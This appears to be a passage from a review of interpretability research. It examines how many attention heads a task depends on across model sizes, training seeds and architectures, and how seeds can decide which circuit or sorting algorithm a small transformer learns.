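Breaking a task took 1 to 6 ablations in Qwen2.5 and 2 to 135 in Pythia. Venkatesh concludes that grouped query attention concentrates circuits, but there are several other possible explanations for the difference.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizers and training recipes as well as attention, and that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without grouping. The factual recall prompts also differed, since Qwen received questions and answers while Pythia received sentences to complete.

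Each ablation also removes more from a Qwen model than from a Pythia model because, as Venkatesh notes, ablating a key-value head disables all the query heads that share it. In the IOI results for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the five highest-scoring heads are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which share one group, so their scores look like five measurements of the same ablation. Counted in query heads, a single ablation on IOI removes seven heads in Qwen2.5 0.5B, six in 1.5B and seven in 7B. The corresponding numbers for Pythia are five, two and three, so Pythia is the more concentrated family by this count. If the induction ablations each removed a different group, they disabled 14, 36 and 42 query heads in the three Qwen models, compared with 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models.

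This does not make the original count wrong, because a value matrix that several heads depend on is a bottleneck that standard attention lacks. Bair and colleagues also found that several heads important for the same task sometimes belonged to one group, which may mean they rely on the same keys and values. But a fair comparison would require ablating the outputs of single query heads in both families, and also groups of six or seven heads in Pythia.

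A third explanation is that ablating these heads damages the model generally. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, the critical heads for both IOI and factual recall are in layer 0. Every later layer depends on layer 0's output, so disabling part of it could disrupt almost anything the model does. As a control for IOI, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. That shows that the top heads are unusual among the model's heads, but not that they are specific to IOI. A better control would measure the effect of the same layer-0 ablation on unrelated tasks and ordinary text.

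The universal heads identified by Bair and colleagues, which were nearly always in the first two layers, make this concern more serious. In Qwen2.5 7B, the universal head was head 3 of layer 0, and ablating it lowered scores by about 40 points on maths and 44 on code, but only 5 on general language tests. Each key-value head in this model serves seven query heads, and head 3 shares its key-value head with Venkatesh's top heads for both IOI and factual recall. However, general damage cannot explain every result, because the critical IOI group in Qwen2.5 0.5B is in the last layer, where few other computations depend on it.

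Venkatesh also claims that factual recall in Qwen undergoes a "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B, where a spread-out circuit collapses into a single bottleneck. The paper contradicts itself on this. According to one passage, Qwen2.5 0.5B needs eight ablations, but the results table lists one, the same as for the larger models. The layer results suggest some difference, since ablating layer 0 cut accuracy by 36.4% in the 0.5B model, 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. However, the paper attributes the last two figures both to ablating one key-value head and to ablating the whole layer. Even without these inconsistencies, three models, only one of them below the supposed threshold, are too few to distinguish a sharp transition from a gradual change or from ordinary variation between training runs.

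In models with grouped query attention, several query heads share a value matrix, so removing that matrix disables all of them at once. Disabling a computation should therefore take fewer ablations in these models. It is still an open question whether grouping also changes how a model divides work among its query heads.

### Numerical comparison across families

The workshop paper *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared individual query heads in six models from several families. The models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and each was right at least 98% of the time. This accuracy makes the task a much better starting point than the rule tasks or IOI in Pythia.

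The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer. They then restored the original output of one head at a time and measured how far the model moved back towards its original answer, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. The last column is calculated from the ten strongest heads they list for each model, so it leaves out the effects of any weaker heads.

| Model | Strongest head | Second head | Effective number among the top ten |
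|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 9.0 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model spreads the task over more heads than the smaller one does, but the larger Qwen3 model uses fewer heads than its smaller counterpart. A researcher who studied only one of these pairs could report a size trend that the other pair contradicts.

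Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Qwen models concentrate the comparison in one or two heads, while Llama and Gemma spread it out. The head effects support this for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of its second strongest, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5 7B.

They also used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a set of vectors, to find where the answer first appears in the residual stream as a separation between "yes" and "no" questions. In the Qwen models, the separation appeared only after the layer containing the strongest head. In Llama it was visible by layer 13, although the strongest head is in layer 15, and in Gemma it began around layer 18, well before the strongest head in layer 25. The top heads in Llama and Gemma therefore seem to pass on or amplify an answer that earlier components have produced.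 This difference in how the models do the task is compatible with Llama having one head that stands out.

Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models both use grouped query attention, so the type of attention cannot explain any difference in concentration between the two families.

Models of the same size can also differ. In Xu's induction experiments, the group of heads whose ablation did the damage had five heads in OLMo 1B and 25 in Pythia 1B. That difference is larger than the gap of six heads between Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B on induction. However, group size is an imperfect measure of concentration here, because Xu found the groups by clustering heads that were active together, and OLMo almost never completed the induction pattern correctly. On ordinary text, ablating a group of heads in Pythia 1B lowered the correct token's logit far more than ablating random groups did, but the increase in loss differed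 much less from that of random groups. Xu takes this as a sign that later components partly compensated for the missing heads.

### Results by study

None of these studies retrained a model. Researchers could repeat some of the Pythia experiments on the ten training runs available at each of two sizes, 160M and 410M, to measure how much the counts vary between runs.

| Study | Models | Measure | Direction as size increases | Training runs per size |
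|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia 70M to 2.8B | Heads and MLPs in the smallest circuit that keeps 80% of performance | More components, clearly so only for greater-than | 1 |
| Wang, rule tasks | Pythia 410M, 1B, 1.4B | Heads that support or oppose the right label | No steady trend in number; opposition is relatively strongest at 410M | 1 |
| Wang, communication map | GPT-2 small, medium, large; Pythia 160M, 2.8B | Induction gain lost without five heads | Less concentrated in both families | 1 |
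| Bair and colleagues | Llama 1B, 3B, 8B; Qwen2.5 3B, 7B, 14B | Accuracy lost without five heads | Depends on the task; less concentrated for multiple-choice knowledge in Llama | 1 |
| Venkatesh | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B; Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B | Heads-to-80% | Pythia: slightly less concentrated for induction, no steady trend for IOI, dependent on the facts chosen for recall. Qwen: little change | 1 |
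| Bhardia and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B; Qwen3 1.7B, 4B; Llama 3 8B; Gemma 2 9B | Effect of restoring one head | Less concentrated in Qwen2.5, more concentrated in Qwen3 | 1 |
| Xu | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B | Damage from ablating a group of heads | Not applicable; the models differ at equal size | 1 |

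## What changes when a language model is retrained with another seed

A difference between a small and a large model may be due to their seeds, so we need to know how much the same measurements vary when only the seed changes. Researchers have compared models retrained with different seeds mainly by where their heads attend and when in training those attention patterns appear. They have rarely ablated heads in many retrained models and counted how many the computation depends on. As a result, much of the evidence on concentration is indirect.

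### Matching heads across 1,210 models

Bali and colleagues made the largest comparison, training 1,210 GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and use either Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. The other two are GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, trained with each algorithm. The team trained each smaller configuration 50 times and each 12-layer one 5 times.

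The researchers chose one refit of each configuration as the anchor and gave each of its heads a stability score in four steps:

1. Run the anchor and another refit on the same prompt. Compare the head's attention pattern with that of every head in the same layer of the other refit, using cosine similarity. This is 1 if two patterns are the same and 0 if they never attend to the same token.
2. Average each similarity over 100 prompts.
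3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best-matching head.
4. Repeat this for all other refits and average the results.

For head $h$ of anchor $m$, with $N$ refits in total, the score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{h' \in \text{refit } n}\ \bar{s}(h, h'),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average from the second step. Looking for the best match avoids the problem that heads have arbitrary numbers. Attention patterns are also easy to compare, because every refit distributes its attention over the same tokens.

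In the 8-layer model with MLPs and 8 heads per layer, trained with Adam, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and was higher again in the last layers. Other configurations showed a similar dip in the middle layers.

At most a small part of this dip arises because heads move between layers. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches in any layer, the scores rose only slightly. Most heads' best matches were still in the same layer, though middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

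### What the matching score can and cannot detect

The score covers only where a head attends, not what it writes. It also has no chance level, so it is hard to say how bad 0.70 is. Consider a head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}}{n}},$$

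which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. The 100 prompts were roughly 15 to 80 tokens long, where the formula gives 0.47 to 0.25. A score of 0.70 is well above that, but it is also the best of eight candidates, and the best of eight unrelated heads will usually beat a typical one.

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and they suggest that longer prompts leave more room for heads to behave differently. But the two heads in the example behave identically at every length, and their similarity still drops by more than half, so the formula could also account for at least some of the measured decline.

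The similarity expected by chance probably differs between layers too. Bali and colleagues found that, within a single model, heads in the same layer were least alike in the middle layers and more alike in the early and late ones. If all heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, each will match almost any head in that layer of a model trained with another seed, so the layer will score high even if training assigns the heads' roles at random. Subtracting the average similarity of all pairs from that of the best match would help to show how much of the dip in middle-layer scores reflects real differences between seeds.

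For questions about concentration, the main limitation is that several heads can share one match. Suppose the anchor has three previous-token heads and another refit has only one. All three will match that one head and score close to 1. If the anchor is instead the model with one such head, that head will also score close to 1. High scores therefore don't show whether two refits use the same number of heads for a job. Bali and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no one-to-one pairing, and it is one for testing whether a kind of head recurs. Detecting a change in the number of heads would require one-to-one pairing, which would leave two of the three heads without a good match.

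### Depth and weight decay

The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models and was largest in the 8- and 12-layer models. In those models, the least stable layer was about 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The 2-, 4- and 8-layer models have the same residual stream width and were trained on the same amount of data, so comparing them isolates the effect of depth fairly well. The 12-layer models are also wider and were trained on more than four times as much text, from a different collection.

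This complicates comparisons of model size, because larger models are usually deeper. If their middle layers vary more between seeds, a single training run is a less reliable sample of a large model than of a small one. The large model would then need more runs, although each one takes more compute.

The gap was also slightly smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in models with 8. That could be a real effect, but we would also expect a smaller gap just from choosing the best of 16 heads instead of the best of 8.

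Training with AdamW instead of Adam made heads more stable across seeds in some models. AdamW is a version of Adam with a separate weight decay step, which shrinks the weights a little at every update. It clearly raised stability scores in 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all models without MLPs, but made little difference in 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. The models predicted text about equally well with either algorithm. The 8-layer result is better evidence than the 12-layer one because the 12-layer AdamW models also had twice the learning rate of their Adam counterparts.

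Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because they had noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. (With only two layers, it can only be 1 or −1.) Query weights and stability both vary with depth, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that large weights cause instability. The AdamW experiment is more convincing because it changes the weight decay directly. A researcher comparing two model sizes should therefore check that both had the same weight decay, since a difference in weight decay could look like an effect of size.

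To test whether the unstable heads matter, Bali and colleagues zero-ablated each head of the anchor and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They then correlated this damage with stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy but became more negative in later layers, so they conclude that unstable heads matter more as depth increases. This conclusion is tentative because, with eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and the ablations cover only one refit per configuration.

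### The residual stream and its rotation

The residual stream varied less between seeds than the heads did. Bali and colleagues measured the stream's similarity across models with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when inputs that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. They scored the heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, so the two measures are on different scales. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs would make the comparison fairer.

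CKA does not change when all the activations of one model are rotated, and models trained with different seeds may differ by just such a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine seeds of Pythia 70M using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of directions, or features, and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them. An autoencoder trained on one seed's residual stream reconstructed another's less accurately than always guessing the average activation would. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two models on one batch of activations. With that rotation applied, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance, within 2.5 percentage points of its result on the model it was trained on.

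The rotations were large and looked random. One way to measure the size of a rotation $R$ is its distance from the identity matrix $I$, which does nothing. For a random rotation in $d$ dimensions, this distance should be close to

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F = \sqrt{2d}.$$

Pythia 70M has a 512-dimensional residual stream, which gives 32, and the fitted rotations agreed with this to within 0.1%. A plausible reason is that nothing in the task favours one orientation, since rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves a transformer's outputs unchanged, at least in simple architectures.

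Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with this account. Before any rotation was applied, almost every feature in one seed's dictionary had a close match in another's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, though a random rotation should misalign these directions as well. McCann concludes that matching dictionaries is a misleading test of whether models share features. Independent replication would help, especially because the evidence comes from one small language model and a toy transformer.

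If retrained models do differ by a rotation of the residual stream, researchers can't use a direction found in one model in another without aligning the two first. But a rotation can't explain why one model has two heads for a job and another has one, because it doesn't change attention patterns or the effects of ablation.

McCann's toy transformer has two layers of four heads and checks whether brackets match. Retraining it gives some evidence that runs differ by more than a rotation. McCann aligned the weights of different runs, then used the effect of ablating each component in one run to predict the effects in the others. The predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69. If the alignment paired the heads correctly, the runs divided the computation differently.

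### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. The score for a head is its average attention from each token to the one before:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A^{(h)}_{i,\,i-1}.$$

The text came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. Trott calculated the score at 16 checkpoints and followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

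The timing was very similar across seeds. The highest score began to rise steeply between steps 512 and 2,000 of 143,000, or after about one to four billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all seeds, sizes and checkpoints. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 for two models of different sizes.

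The runs probably agree less closely than these figures suggest. Only one released checkpoint, at step 1,000, lies between steps 512 and 2,000, so a difference of several hundred steps between two runs could go undetected. Curves that start low, rise once and stay high will also correlate strongly even if they rise at somewhat different times. Still, all these runs formed their previous-token heads in the first 2% of training.

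Trott's data make it possible to compare the differences due to size with those due to the seed, a comparison missing from the published size studies. Trott placed every model on a two-dimensional map according to how well its curve correlated with the others, then found the centre of each size's nine seeds. For each size, the table shows the average distance from its centre to the other sizes' centres, divided by the average distance from its seeds to that centre.

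| Size | Distance between sizes relative to spread between seeds |
|---|---|
| 14M | 11.4 |
| 70M | 3.4 |
| 160M | 2.4 |
| 410M | 4.0 |

The ratio is above 1 at every size, so size affects these curves more than the seed does. One run of Pythia 14M would have been enough to see that its curve differs from those of larger models. At 160M, the differences between seeds are no longer small compared with the differences between sizes.

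Larger models formed previous-token heads slightly earlier, and their highest scores rose faster and peaked higher. The peak could be higher partly because larger models have more heads to take the maximum over, with 384 in Pythia 410M compared with 24 in Pythia 14M. The peak also doesn't measure concentration, because a model with one strong previous-token head could have the same maximum as a model with ten.

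The previous-token head's layer was less consistent across seeds than its timing. In Pythia 14M, the head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. The depth is roughly the same, but the difference could matter in a six-layer model, because a head in layer 4 leaves only two layers in which an induction head can use its output. The positions of previous-token heads agreed little between model sizes, although later layers generally attended less to the previous token.

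Trott measured only where the heads attend, so these results don't show that the strongest previous-token head has the same function in every seed, or that the model relies on it to the same degree in each.

### Disambiguation heads in Pythia 14M

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used the same nine Pythia 14M seeds to study a more specific task, how models handle words with several meanings. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. To measure whether the model tells the meanings apart, they checked how well distances between its representations of the noun predicted people's judgements of how related the two uses are.

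Performance improved abruptly at about the same point in all nine seeds. The largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in roughly half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

The two studies may have measured many of the same heads, so this may not be independent confirmation of Trott's result. In the original sentences, the disambiguating word always comes directly before the noun, so any previous-token head will attend to it. In the main Pythia 14M run, the top head, head 2 of layer 3, put 76% of its attention on that word. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mainly to "of", while head 1 in the same layer still attended to "friendly". They did not report this test for the other seeds, so the split between layers 3 and 4 may just be the same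 split already seen in previous-token heads.

Rivière and Trott also disabled heads, but only in the main runs of Pythia 14M and 410M. They chose two heads in the 14M model and six in the 410M model, and set each head's query and key matrices to zero, which largely prevents it from attending to some tokens more than others. As a control, they disabled other heads in the same layers. Disabling the chosen heads reduced performance about 30 times as much in the 14M model as in the 410M model. In the 410M model's best-performing layer, disabling the chosen heads reduced performance no more than disabling the control heads.

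One suggested explanation is that Pythia 410M has more overlap between its heads, since it has 16 times as many as the small model. This may well be right, but the comparison uses only one run per size. A single head is also about 4% of the small model's heads and 0.3% of the large one's, so disabling one removes a much larger share of the small model's attention. Repeating the ablations on the nine other public runs of each size would show whether a ratio of 30 is typical or the two main runs happened to be far apart.

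### How many heads each refit has for a job

The most direct evidence comes from a very small language model. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) retrained a two-layer model four times. It had eight heads per layer, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They sorted the heads into types, partly by their attention patterns. The labels below give the layer and the head, both counted from 0.

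| Run | Current-token head | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:5 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:6 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:2 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:6 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Every run has all three types of head, and each type appears in the same layer across runs. This is expected for the induction heads, which need a previous-token head in an earlier layer. But two runs have two induction heads and two have one. If a large model had one induction head and a small model had two, the difference would be no larger than what retraining this model with another seed can produce.

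In all four runs, the number of previous-token heads equals the number of induction heads. This could mean the heads form in pairs, but four runs are too few to tell. If each run had one or two heads of each type with equal probability, the numbers would agree in all four runs by chance one time in 16.

The matches between runs are no evidence that a head's number is related to its type. Across all pairs of runs, there are four cases in which a head with the same number has the same one of these three types in both runs. Head 0:1, for example, is a previous-token head in runs 1 and 2, and head 1:6 is an induction head in runs 1 and 3. If the heads of each type were placed at random within their layer, we would also expect exactly four such cases on average.

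Run 1 divides induction between two partly specialised heads. Wang and colleagues compared them using the refined local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex a component is from how much the loss rises when its weights change slightly. The two heads had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text, but head 1:6 had a clearly higher one on computer code. When the researchers ablated head 1:6, the worst-affected predictions often involved punctuation and special characters. If another run has only one induction head, we cannot tell from that number alone whether the head covers both kinds of text or the model is worse at one of them.

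How the heads developed varied less between runs than how many there were. Heads of the same type had similarly shaped coefficient curves over training, and groupings based on run 1 mostly carried over to the other runs. But some runs lacked the phase of training in which the coefficient of the whole model falls.

### Counts that vary fivefold in a video model

Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) report a much larger variation in the number of heads in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*. They trained models that generate 16-frame video clips by gradually removing noise. The size of the variation may not carry over to language models, but the video models also use attention heads, some of which exchange information between frames. Ha and colleagues scored each of these heads by how strongly it concentrates on a few frames, from 0 if it attends equally to all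 16 to a value approaching 1 if it picks out a single frame. They counted a head as specialised if its score rose by more than 0.1 during training and the score's curve passed a statistical test for a change in trend.

| Model size | Heads between frames | Specialised heads in each run | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 306M | 256 | 17, 10, 21 | 7%, 4%, 8% |
| 760M, main analysis | 448 | 16, 23 | 4%, 5% |
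| 760M, fewer checkpoints | 448 | 15, 81, 16 | 3%, 18%, 4% |
| 1.03B | 588 | 75, 26, 23 | 13%, 4%, 4% |

Three seeds of the 760M model gave 15, 81 and 16 specialised heads when counted from 16 checkpoints in the first 38,000 steps. Ha and colleagues treat these counts only as a diagnostic, because the study sets a minimum of 20 checkpoints. Two of the three runs also appear in the main analysis, which extends to 95,000 steps. If the counts are listed in the same order, the run with 81 specialised heads later had 23, which would mean that the count depended heavily on when in the run the researchers took it.

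The 1.03B counts, which come from the full set of checkpoints, still vary threefold between runs. A team that had only the first run of the 760M and 1.03B models would find 16 and 75 specialised heads, and might conclude that specialisation spreads as models grow. With equally correct measurements, a team that had only the second runs would find 23 and 26, so the larger model would have a slightly smaller share of specialised heads. Ha and colleagues warn against attributing differences between their model sizes to parameter count, since the architecture, batch size and checkpoints also differ.

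They attribute the unstable counts to the cutoff, because many heads have a rise close to 0.1. If a group of these heads rises slightly more in one run than in another, the count can jump even though no head has changed much. Heads-to-80% has a similar weakness, since small shifts in several minor heads can push performance across the 80% line. The effective number of heads has no such cutoff, so it should vary less, though it can still vary.

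Every run had some specialised heads in the first layer, but which heads specialised was not consistent between runs. The two main 760M runs had five specialised heads in common by number, all in the first layer. That is more than the 0.8 expected by chance across the whole model, but close to the four expected by chance within the first layer, where each run had 8 specialised heads out of 16. Outside the first layer, there was no convincing agreement.

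The same kinds of head recurred across runs. In most of the recognisable patterns in the 760M runs, each frame attended either to itself or to its neighbours. Ha and colleagues could not show that these heads affect video quality, so the counts describe where heads attend and don't measure how much the model depends on them.

### What recurs, from most to least reliable

| Rank | Property | Agreement between refits | Main evidence |
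|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The type of head exists | Present in every refit examined | Previous-token and induction heads in all four runs of Wang and colleagues; strong previous-token attention in all of Trott's seeds |
| 2 | When it forms | Within about the same 2% of training | Trott; Rivière and Trott |
| 3 | Its rough depth | Usually the same or a neighbouring layer, with more scatter in the middle of deep models | Bali and colleagues; Trott |
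| 4 | How many heads there are | One or two in a very small language model; threefold differences or more in a video model | Wang and colleagues; Ha and colleagues |
| 5 | Its exact place in the layer | No better than chance | Wang and colleagues; Ha and colleagues |

The top and bottom of this ranking are the most certain. The types at the top are simple and useful for predicting text, so it is unsurprising that they appear in every run. Rarer types may recur less reliably. The bottom place follows from the arbitrary numbering of heads, and the data are consistent with it.

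It is less certain that timing is more regular than depth across seeds, because researchers have measured them on different scales. Trott's checkpoints are too far apart to show small differences in timing, while a shift of a single layer is always visible. With more frequent checkpoints, timing might look no more regular than depth.

The number of heads ranks fourth, but the evidence is limited to four runs of one tiny language model and nine runs of a video model. Both studies counted heads mainly by how they attend, not by how much the model depends on them. A retrained model with two induction heads may depend almost entirely on one of them, and a retrained model with one may have a backup that looks inactive until that head fails. Heads-to-80% could therefore vary between retrained models either more or less than these counts do.

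## When the learned algorithm itself depends on the seed

Counting heads in retrained language models shows only part of what a seed can change. Researchers can train hundreds of small transformers on one known rule and work out which algorithm each one learned. In several such experiments, the seed determined which algorithm the model learned, and sometimes how many heads it needed.

### Two ways to sort a list

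The clearest example is sorting. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The model receives the list and then outputs the numbers one at a time, from smallest to largest. One attention layer is enough for this task. All runs used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

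Every model learned to sort lists of 16 almost perfectly. When the researchers ablated the second layer's head, some models still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero, with hardly any in between. Ablating the first layer's head broke every model, so some runs had learned to sort with one head and others with two. Of 100 models trained with different seeds on numbers from 1 to 128, 26% needed both heads.

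Suppose a one-head model has just output 40, and the next numbers in order are 47, 52 and 60. Its head attends most strongly to 47 and somewhat to 52 and 60, so it passes on a mixture of the three. Gatmiry and colleagues think the MLPs then pick out the right number.

In the two-head models, the division of work depends on the gap to the next number. If the gap is small, the first head can often find the number alone. If it is large, the second head finds it almost alone. At intermediate gaps, the first head seems to narrow the range for the second. After 40, it attends to a number a little higher up, say 52, and the second head then attends mainly to numbers between the two. When the researchers forced the first head to attend to numbers they had chosen, the number that the second head attended to most rose with the chosen number and rarely went above it.

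At a gap of 1, most of the two-head models still found the next number after losing the second head, but a minority did not.

### Why only one algorithm works on longer lists

The two-head models sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, and the one-head models failed on them. Gatmiry and colleagues trace the difference to gaps. If a list contains $K$ different numbers between 1 and $N$, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

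$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}.$$

With numbers up to 128, the average gap between neighboring numbers in sorted order is 7.6 for a list of 16 and 2.0 for a list of 64. In a list of all 128 numbers, every gap is 1. One-head models cannot sort a run of consecutive numbers even at the training length, but such lists are so rare in training that the models' measured accuracy is still perfect. Longer lists contain many small gaps, and the head's attention spreads over more candidates. The head gave noticeable weight to about 3.6 numbers at the training length and 8.7 at eight times that length. For the first head of the two-head models, the count rose from about 1.5 to 3.1.

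The failure seems to come from the training data, since one-head models trained on lists of 64 could sort consecutive numbers perfectly. Using more layers does not always help either. In the task of finding the smallest number in a list, models that used only the first layer did better on long lists. In a third task, about paying a sum with given coins, the models fell along a more continuous range instead of into two clear groups.

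"Find the next larger number" describes both kinds of sorting model, just as a broad enough description covers both the Clock and Pizza networks for modular addition. But it doesn't specify how many heads the model needs, which is what a study of concentration measures.

### What decides which algorithm a run learns

Small changes to the set-up moved the share of two-head models from 0% to 100%. In the table, the initial scale is the standard deviation of a layer's random starting weights, and the width is the length of the residual stream vector.

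| Set-up | Share of seeds that need both heads |
|---|---|
| Initial scale 0.01 in both layers | 26% |
| Second layer raised to 0.013 | 100% |
| First layer raised to 0.012 | 0% |
| Width 32 | 100% |
| Width 80 | 0% |
| Numbers up to 64 | Almost none |
| Numbers up to 512 | Most |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger initial weights receives larger gradients and so develops useful structure sooner. If the first layer solves the task early, little error remains to train the second layer. In support of this, the second head of a one-head model almost never attends to the number the model is about to write.

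In the width results, model size does affect concentration. A model of width 32 needs two heads and a model of width 80 needs one, and this holds for other seeds too. But the share of models that need both heads falls below 50% between widths 60 and 62, and near that point a single run per size is unreliable. If 60% of the narrower models and 40% of the wider ones needed both heads, a comparison of one run each would find more heads in the narrower model 36% of the time, fewer heads 16% of the time, and no difference 48% of the time.

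### Spare layers and spare heads

Models with four layers varied even more. When all layers had the same initial scale, models needed two, three or four of them to sort, depending on the seed, and none of the 50 runs could sort with one. When the researchers halved the initial scale of every layer after the first, 14 of the 50 learned to sort with the first layer alone.

Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer models with two heads, each wide enough to perform the whole computation alone. In all 20, ablating either head destroyed most of the accuracy. In two-layer models with two heads per layer, the seed affected whether the model used the second layer, but a model needed both heads in any layer it used. The same was true with up to three heads per layer. With four or eight, models that used the second layer more often had heads there that the researchers could remove without hurting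 performance.

A model can therefore need more heads than the task requires. One head is enough to sort, but a model given two learns to depend on both. Heads-to-80% may be only 1, as in the AND case, even though every head in the layer is necessary.

Adding a second head to each layer also let models sort longer lists whether or not they used the second layer. Which algorithm a model learned was therefore linked to success on longer lists only in models with one head per layer.

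### Three induction circuits in one model

For induction, the seed can determine which layers carry the circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with three attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. The model is given four pairs of tokens, then the first token of one of those pairs, and must output that pair's second token. An induction circuit needs a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer, so it can form in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3.

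Under certain assumptions, Musat and colleagues proved that if the weights start out as a combination of a few interpretable operations, training keeps them in that form. They could therefore describe the three circuits with seven numbers:

- $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are how strongly the heads in layers 1 and 2 attend to the previous token.
- $\beta$, $\beta'$ and $\beta''$ are how strongly a later head matches the current token against what an earlier head wrote. They stand for layer 2 reading from layer 1, layer 3 reading from layer 1, and layer 3 reading from layer 2.
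- $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are how strongly the output uses what the heads in layers 2 and 3 copied.

For several thousand seeds, they drew the starting values of $\beta$ and $\beta''$ at random between 0 and 0.6 and set everything else to zero. After training, they measured the loss with only one circuit kept at a time and counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner.

| Layers | Parts of the circuit | Starting values that favour it |
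|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$ | Large $\beta$ and large $\beta''$ |
| 1 and 3 | $\alpha, \beta', \gamma'$ | Larger $\beta$ |
| 2 and 3 | $\alpha', \beta'', \gamma'$ | Large $\beta''$ |

Why does one circuit usually win, when all three could grow together? A related result for a two-layer model suggests an answer. There, an induction circuit competes with memorised pairs, such as "Alan" followed by "Turing". Memorisation develops first and answers many of the queries correctly, which leaves almost no error on them from which the induction circuit could learn. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining queries in which a common token has an unusual partner. Memorisation multiplies the induction circuit's average gradient by about

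$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v .$$

If 20% of queries involve rare tokens and 10% of the others have an unusual partner, the gradient falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of what it would otherwise be. Two induction circuits answer the same queries, so by the same reasoning, once one works, the other should receive almost no gradient.

A head start does not fully explain the winner. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need a large $\beta''$, which belongs to a rival. Musat and colleagues offer this explanation:

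1. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 both use $\alpha$, so each helps the other's previous-token head to develop.
2. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both of them, because it uses the same layers for different purposes.
3. A large $\beta''$ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3.
4. If $\beta$ is also large, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 can then win.

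The boundaries between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and the other two circuits are sharp, so a tiny change in the starting values can change which one the model learns.

All three circuits use two heads, so here the seed changes where the computation happens but not how concentrated it is. The researchers varied only two starting values and, after every training step, removed any change outside the seven numbers. The experiment therefore shows that initial weights can determine which circuit forms, but not how often each would form under ordinary random initialisation.

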